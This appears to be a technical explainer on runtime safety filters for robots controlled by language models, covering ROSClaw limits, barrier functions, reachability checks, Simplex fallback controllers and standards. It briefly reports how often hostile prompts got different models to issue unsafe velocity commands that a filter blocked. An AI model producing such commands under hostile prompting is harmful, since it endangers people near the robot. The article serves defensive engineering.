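| Model | TurtleBot3 | Go2 (four legs) | G1 (humanoid) | Median excess on TurtleBot3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
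| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 34 | 38 | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43 | 48 | 54 | 57% |

None of the blocked commands reached a robot. The differences between models are more informative because they show how much more often the filter intervenes with some models than with others. The prompts were hostile, so these rates don't represent ordinary use.

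All four models had the limits in their prompts. When the team removed the numbers from the prompts but still enforced the limits, GPT-5.2's rate on the TurtleBot3 rose from 9% to 12%.

ROSClaw's limits leave two large gaps. First, they apply only to velocities that the model sends directly. If the model sends a navigation goal instead, ROSClaw checks that navigation is a permitted interface and logs the goal, but doesn't check the destination. It would therefore allow a trip to an invented storeroom, and the navigation software would choose the speeds. Second, ROSClaw sets no workspace limits, which restrict where a robot may move. Such a limit might keep an arm's gripper inside an imaginary box or keep a cart out of certain areas of the map. Cardenas and colleagues say developers could add keep-out zones to the same checking code.

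A fixed speed limit also stays the same whatever the surroundings, so a limit of 1.0 m/s allows that speed even half a metre from a wall. ROSClaw has an optional guard that blocks forward motion when the laser scanner detects an obstacle within 0.35 m. To stop from 1.0 m/s in that distance, a robot has to brake at 1.4 m/s² or more even if it reacts instantly, and a heavily loaded cart may not be able to brake that hard.

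The last protection in ROSClaw is an emergency stop, /estop, which halts the robot whatever the model is doing. An emergency stop should depend as little as possible on the system it interrupts. If the stop signal uses the same Wi-Fi link as the commands, a failed link will disable both. In *A Biomimetic Dual-Brain Architecture for Robotics*, Liang proposes running the emergency stop on a small controller on the robot, alongside a watchdog timer that triggers a safe response when the main software stops responding.

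### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the speed limit depend on the situation. An engineer writes a function h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall minus the minimum safe distance. If the robot is 0.9 m from the wall and the minimum safe distance is 0.5 m, h is 0.4 m.

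The filter then limits how fast h may shrink. In the simplest version of the rule that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) give in *Control Barrier Functions*, h may shrink no faster than αh, where α is a constant that the engineer chooses:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

When the robot drives straight at the wall at speed v, h shrinks at exactly that speed, so dh/dt = −v. Substituting this into the rule gives

v ≤ αh

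With α = 1 per second and h = 0.4 m, the highest permitted speed is 0.4 m/s. If the reasoning layer's command leads to a speed of 1.0 m/s, the filter cuts it to 0.4 m/s. As the robot gets closer, the limit falls:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted speed | A command of 1.0 m/s becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.4 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
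| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 m | −0.1 m/s | Reverse at 0.1 m/s |

The robot slows as it approaches the 0.5 m line and never crosses it, however long the command to drive at 1.0 m/s continues. Starting from h = 0.4 m, it has about 0.15 m left after one second and 0.02 m after three. If a slippery floor or a sensor error carries the robot past the line, the same rule makes it back away (last row).

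Some earlier versions of the method required that h never shrink. Ames and colleagues call this stronger than necessary, since it would keep the robot from approaching the wall even from the far end of a hall. The newer rule restricts the robot only as much as safety requires.

When a robot can move in several directions, the filter computes the permitted command that differs least from the original. For example, a robot that can also move sideways might receive a command for 1.0 m/s forward and 0.3 m/s to the left. If the wall is straight ahead and h is 0.4 m, the filter reduces the forward speed to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. A fixed limit that refuses the whole command would have stopped movement in both directions.

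The value of α determines how late and how hard the robot brakes. In this example, braking from a speed v requires a deceleration of up to αv. With α = 1, a robot at 1.0 m/s begins to slow when h is 1 m and needs 1 m/s². With α = 4, it begins at 0.25 m and needs 4 m/s², which its brakes may not provide. The calculation also assumes that the robot reaches each new speed instantly, so a filter for a heavy robot has to include the limits of its motors.

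The rule is stricter when a person is walking towards the robot. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the gap closes at v + 1.4, and the rule becomes v ≤ αh − 1.4. At h = 0.4 m, the robot would have to reverse at 1.0 m/s. If a wall is behind it, no available command satisfies the rule, and the robot needs a fallback.

The filter uses the current distance, so it limits the speed correctly even if the command is based on a three-second-old image. It also doesn't need names, so it can check the movements that vision-language-action models output. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites two groups that added barrier-function filters to robot policies of this kind.

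According to Liang, the guarantee holds only if the model of the robot's motion is accurate enough, the measurements are reliable and on time, and a permitted command exists at every step.

A filter that silently corrects commands can hide the fault that produced them. Liang therefore suggests recording the difference between each requested command and the one the robot executed. In the example, the difference is 0.6 m/s. A small correction near a wall is normal, but large corrections throughout a trip suggest that the plan doesn't fit the surroundings. Liang would use these records to retrain the planner, though they could also be used to alert an operator.

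### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis checks several steps of motion before the robot takes the first. The software computes the reachable set, which contains every position the robot could occupy at each step, given the uncertainty about its starting point and movement. If this set doesn't overlap any obstacle, the plan is safe.

Suppose a robot receives a command to drive at 0.5 m/s for 1.5 s, which should take it 0.75 m ahead. Its starting position is uncertain by 2 cm and its speed by 10%, so it could end up anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.85 m ahead. If there is a box 0.8 m ahead, the software rejects the command, even though the robot would probably stop short of the box.

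Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, applied this to velocities written by GPT-4o. The model received the robot's position, its laser readings and the distance to the goal, and returned speeds and turning rates for the next three steps. The filter then worked as follows:

1. It computed the reachable set for each step. Instead of using a hand-written model of the robot, it estimated the possible movements from 600 steps of recorded driving in an empty area.
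2. It checked whether any of these sets overlapped an obstacle.
3. If one did, it adjusted the speeds gradually to move the sets away from the obstacle.
4. If it found no safe adjustment within one time step, the robot continued with the last plan that had passed. Every such plan ends in a stop.

The team's proof depends on the last step. A stationary robot is safe because it can stay where it is. If the robot has a safe plan at one moment, then at the next it either finds a new safe plan or finishes the old one and stops.

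In simulation with a TurtleBot3, a check took 0.04 s with three obstacles and three planned steps, and 0.22 s with five obstacles and ten steps. Even the longest check took less time than waiting for GPT-4o, which could supply at most about 1.5 plans a second. The robot could pass within 0.1 m of obstacles, but had to stay 0.5 m away with a simpler filter that checked only one step ahead. A JetRacer, a small physical car, also reached its goal among several boxes. Hafez and colleagues report no collisions in their simulated test conditions but don't give the number of runs, so the results show that the method works but not how reliably.

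The filter has to be able to stop the robot by itself. In the tests, GPT-4o sometimes answered with a speed of zero and left the robot standing, so the team told it to choose at least 0.1 m/s. After that, only the filter could bring the speed down to zero.

The proof also assumes that obstacles don't move and that the robot detects all of them instantly. In the simulated house, the scanner took one reading every 5° across a 90° field of view. Two metres away, neighbouring beams are about 17 cm apart, so a chair leg could fit between them. The real car got its position from ten motion-capture cameras in the laboratory, which a robot in a home would not have. Dwedar and colleagues' two-robot system makes the same kind of check for a robot near a moving person.

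The assumption about obstacles matters most in the fourth step, where the robot falls back on the last approved plan when the new command has failed. If a person has stepped into the robot's path since that plan was checked, the fallback is itself a stale command. Near people, it would be safer to brake at once or to check the old plan against new sensor readings first.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

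The Simplex architecture switches to a simpler controller when the main one becomes dangerous, instead of correcting the main controller's commands. It combines a capable controller that has not been proved safe, a simple controller that has been proved safe, and a monitor that selects which one controls the machine. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update control software during operation.

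*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that the simple controller can keep the system safe or make it safe again. On a delivery robot, the language model and the navigation software might find the ward, avoid trolleys and call the lift, while the simple controller can only brake in a straight line. Braking this way takes a few lines of code, which an engineer can test thoroughly.

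The monitor is harder to design. As Samani and Atkeson point out, it must switch early enough for the fallback to prevent the violation. Suppose a cart drives at 1.0 m/s and can brake at 1.0 m/s². It needs

v² / 2a = 1.0² / (2 × 1.0) = 0.5 m

to stop. If the monitor and the brakes take 0.1 s to react, the cart covers another 0.1 m. The monitor therefore has to hand over at least 0.6 m before the obstacle. If it waits until 0.4 m, the cart will hit the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s, although nothing had gone wrong at the moment of the switch. Hobbs and colleagues give a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller could save it.

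The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the capable controller takes over again once the system is safe and stable. With a phantom command, this rule could make a cart creep towards a wall in jerks. A cart that has stopped in front of the wall is safe and stable, so the monitor returns control, the old command drives the cart forward, and the monitor stops it again. Hobbs and colleagues describe a latched alternative, in which the backup keeps control until a specified condition holds. For a robot with a language model, a sensible condition would be a new plan based on a new observation.

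Researchers disagree somewhat about which approach gives smoother motion. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, say that filters which compute a correction at every step cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues count smooth corrections among the advantages of barrier functions. According to Jäger and colleagues, the drawback of Simplex is that the capable controller may operate only in situations from which engineers have shown that the trusted one can recover. If engineers can show this for only a small region, the robot will often switch to the trusted controller unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues therefore give a mobile robot several trusted controllers and choose between them according to the situation, which enlarges the region.

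### What a filter lets through

Suppose the reasoning layer sends a hospital robot carrying medicine to room 14 instead of room 12. If the corridor is clear and the robot keeps to its speed limit and brakes for everyone it meets, all four kinds of filter would pass every command, and the wrong patient would receive the medicine. As Samani and Atkeson put it, a filter blocks only the violations that its model can predict. A model of distances and speeds has no information about which patient the medicine is for.

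The table compares a fixed speed limit with a filter that predicts collisions from current sensor readings.

| Wrong command | Fixed speed limit | Collision filter |
|---|---|---|
| Drive at an invented speed of 50 m/s | Blocks or reduces it | Reduces it near obstacles |
| Keep driving, though a person has stepped in front | Passes it | Slows or stops the robot |
| Put a cube down where a glass now stands | Passes it | Blocks it only if the sensors cover the table |
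| Drive to an invented storeroom | Passes it | Passes it if the way is clear |
| Take medicine to the wrong room | Passes it | Passes it |

Collision filters therefore seem to help more with stale commands than with fabricated ones. A stale command often becomes dangerous because something has moved into the robot's path, which a sensor can detect. But a fabricated destination may be physically harmless to reach, so the filter may have no collision to prevent.

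Like a model judge, a filter shares the planner's errors if it relies on the same outdated map. If someone has put a cabinet in the corridor since the map was made, both will treat the corridor as clear. To reduce shared faults, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. For example, a laser beam may pass through a glass door. A second laser scanner would miss the door too, but an ultrasonic sensor would probably detect it.

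Even live readings are slightly old, so the designer has to increase the safe distance by the most the gap could have shrunk since the reading was taken.

Researchers have begun to build filters that also account for meaning. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending them to what an AI system tells people. In its example, an assistant helping someone heat food would specify a microwave-safe bowl before the person picks an unsuitable one. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests a filter whose constraint is given in words. In a block-stacking task, the filter usually guided the arm to the specified cube, but the arm completed the full stack much less often. In other tasks, the filter treated the object named in the constraint differently from a harmless one, so it wasn't avoiding everything.

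Such a filter might keep the hospital robot out of room 14, but only if it had the user's original request for room 12, which the dispatch gate also needs. It could also misread that request, as the planner could. A barrier function based on distance doesn't use the request at all, which is a good reason to keep one underneath the filter.

### Choosing the fallback

When a filter finds no safe command, or a gate refuses one and nothing replaces it, the robot needs a fallback action. The obvious one is stopping, which takes different forms on different machines. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles and vertical-takeoff aircraft can come to rest in a safe place, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying and can circle instead. The table adds two common kinds of robot.

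| Robot | Usual fallback | What may happen if the power simply goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled cart | Brake to a stop | It coasts, or rolls down a ramp |
| Drone with several rotors | Hover, then land | It falls |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circle at a safe height | It loses height and must land where it can |
| Walking robot | Finish the step, then stand or crouch | It falls over |
| Arm holding a load | Hold its position | It sinks or drops the load |

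Even a cart can't always brake at full force safely. If its load has a centre of mass 1.0 m above the floor and 0.2 m behind the front wheels, the cart will tip forward at a deceleration of about 2 m/s². A designer might then limit braking to 1.5 m/s² and use the same limit in the filter. The stopping distance from 1.0 m/s would be 0.33 m. Where the cart stops matters too, because stopping in a fire doorway or halfway into a lift creates a new hazard.

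A walking robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground falls roughly like a stick balanced on its end, and a small lean doubles about every 0.2 s. Its balance controller therefore has to keep running during the fallback, so the filter should replace the goal with "stand still" and leave the motors on.

For an arm, the right fallback depends on what it is touching. It should hold position when the gripper is carrying a pan of hot water, but give way or back off when it has pinned somebody's hand against the table. To distinguish the two, the arm needs a force sensor or an estimate of force from its motor currents.

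The fallback must not depend on the part that has failed. A drone needs an estimate of its position to hover in one place. If that estimate has failed, a hovering drone will drift, and landing is probably better. It therefore helps to have several fallbacks to try in order. Liang lists a safety hold, slowing down, hovering and an emergency stop as possible fallbacks when no command meets all the constraints. A designer has to choose the order for each robot, since an emergency stop that cuts the power would be the worst choice for a drone in the air.

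### What safety standards add

According to Feng and colleagues, safety standards developed along two lines. One is functional safety, the subject of IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, which aims to prevent harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. Engineers analyse the hazards and assign each safety-related function a Safety Integrity Level, a grade for how reliably it has to work. For example, an emergency stop with a high level cannot depend on a program that crashes once a week.

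The second line began with robots that work beside people. ISO/TS 15066 defines ways for people and robots to share a task and sets limits on force, pressure and energy based on what the human body can withstand. Speed filters help meet these limits because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. An arm with a moving mass of 20 kg carries 10 joules at 1.0 m/s but only 1.6 joules at 0.4 m/s.

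Both lines of argument support keeping the protective function separate from the language model. Hobbs and colleagues cite civil aviation, where an "extremely improbable" failure is one that occurs no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, and would have to start again after every model update. A short program that brakes a cart is much easier to verify than the model.

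Feng and colleagues also suggest how to measure whether these protections work. For filters, they would record how often the robot satisfies its barrier-function constraints and how quickly the hardware interlocks respond. For fallbacks, they would inject faults and measure how often and how quickly the robot recovers. A team could add phantom commands to those faults, for example by replaying an old velocity command while a dummy stands in the robot's path.
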